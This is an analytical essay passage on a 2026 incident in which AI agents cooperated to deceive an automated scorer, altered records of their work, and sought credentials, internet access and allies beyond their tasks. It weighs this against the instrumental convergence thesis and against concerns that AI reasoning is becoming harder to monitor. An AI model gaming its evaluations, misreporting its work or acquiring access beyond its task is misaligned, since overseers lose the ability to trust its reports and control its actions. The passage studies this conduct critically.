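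Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks the incident was far more serious than any before it. Moody quotes her view that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, it feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that another increase in their ambition and cooperation could give them a motive. Moody objects to calling such agents "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person, but he admits it is hard to describe what they did without human terms.

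Cotra is right that the agents' cooperation and ability went far beyond earlier cases, but their aims were narrow. According to METR, whenever agents explained why they wanted to alter the records of their work, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. About 7% of the records investigators examined contained small alterations, and people would have relied on these records too. An agent that wanted to hide from people would already have had some of the tools to do it.

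METR could say this much about motives because it could read the agents' written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If later models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, investigators may learn what an agent took but have no good way to find out why.

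### Does the thesis predict how AI systems behave?

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (October 2026), Arepo, who writes on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the use of instrumental convergence to explain AI behaviour, and the Hugging Face attack in particular. Arepo thinks the thesis is one of many sweeping predictions made before there was any evidence, few of which have come true. Arepo also argues that people have used the term so vaguely that it may never have predicted anything definite, and that even on the best interpretation Arepo can find, it does much worse than a good general model of AI behaviour should. Arepo wants to replace it with something better grounded in evidence, and describes the post as a work in progress by a non-expert.

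Defenders of the thesis can point out that the attack looks like a good example of it. Agents with many different tasks all sought information, credentials, internet access and allies, though nobody had given them any of these as a goal. This is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, years before anyone could have tested it.

The example is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks, because the agents had similar goals. Each had its own software to attack, but they were all trying to get a pass from the same scorer, so it isn't surprising that they all tried to learn how it worked. A proper test would give agents unrelated goals, such as translating letters and designing bridges, and see whether they went after the same resources.

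Arepo's complaint is strongest when the thesis is used to explain differences between systems. Help from outsiders would presumably have been about equally useful to every model in AISI's test, yet Mythos 5 went beyond the task in about one run in five and GPT-5.6 Sol in one in 35. The agents on the wiki protected a resource, while some on the message board gave up their own runs. Someone who knew only that survival and resources are useful for most goals couldn't have predicted which models would misbehave, or when.

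A defender could answer that the thesis was never meant to predict behaviour by itself. Goal Realization is about what would be useful to an agent, and we need to know the agent's values, training and opportunities to work out whether it will pursue those things. This is reasonable, and Yudkowsky said something similar when he described the thesis as being about the range of possible agents. But it gives up Omohundro's original hope of predicting what a machine will do while knowing almost nothing about it. The thesis then has a more modest use, which is to help developers decide where to look. Someone who took it seriously before July 2026 would have had a reason to check whether agents with impossible tasks could reach each other or find passwords.
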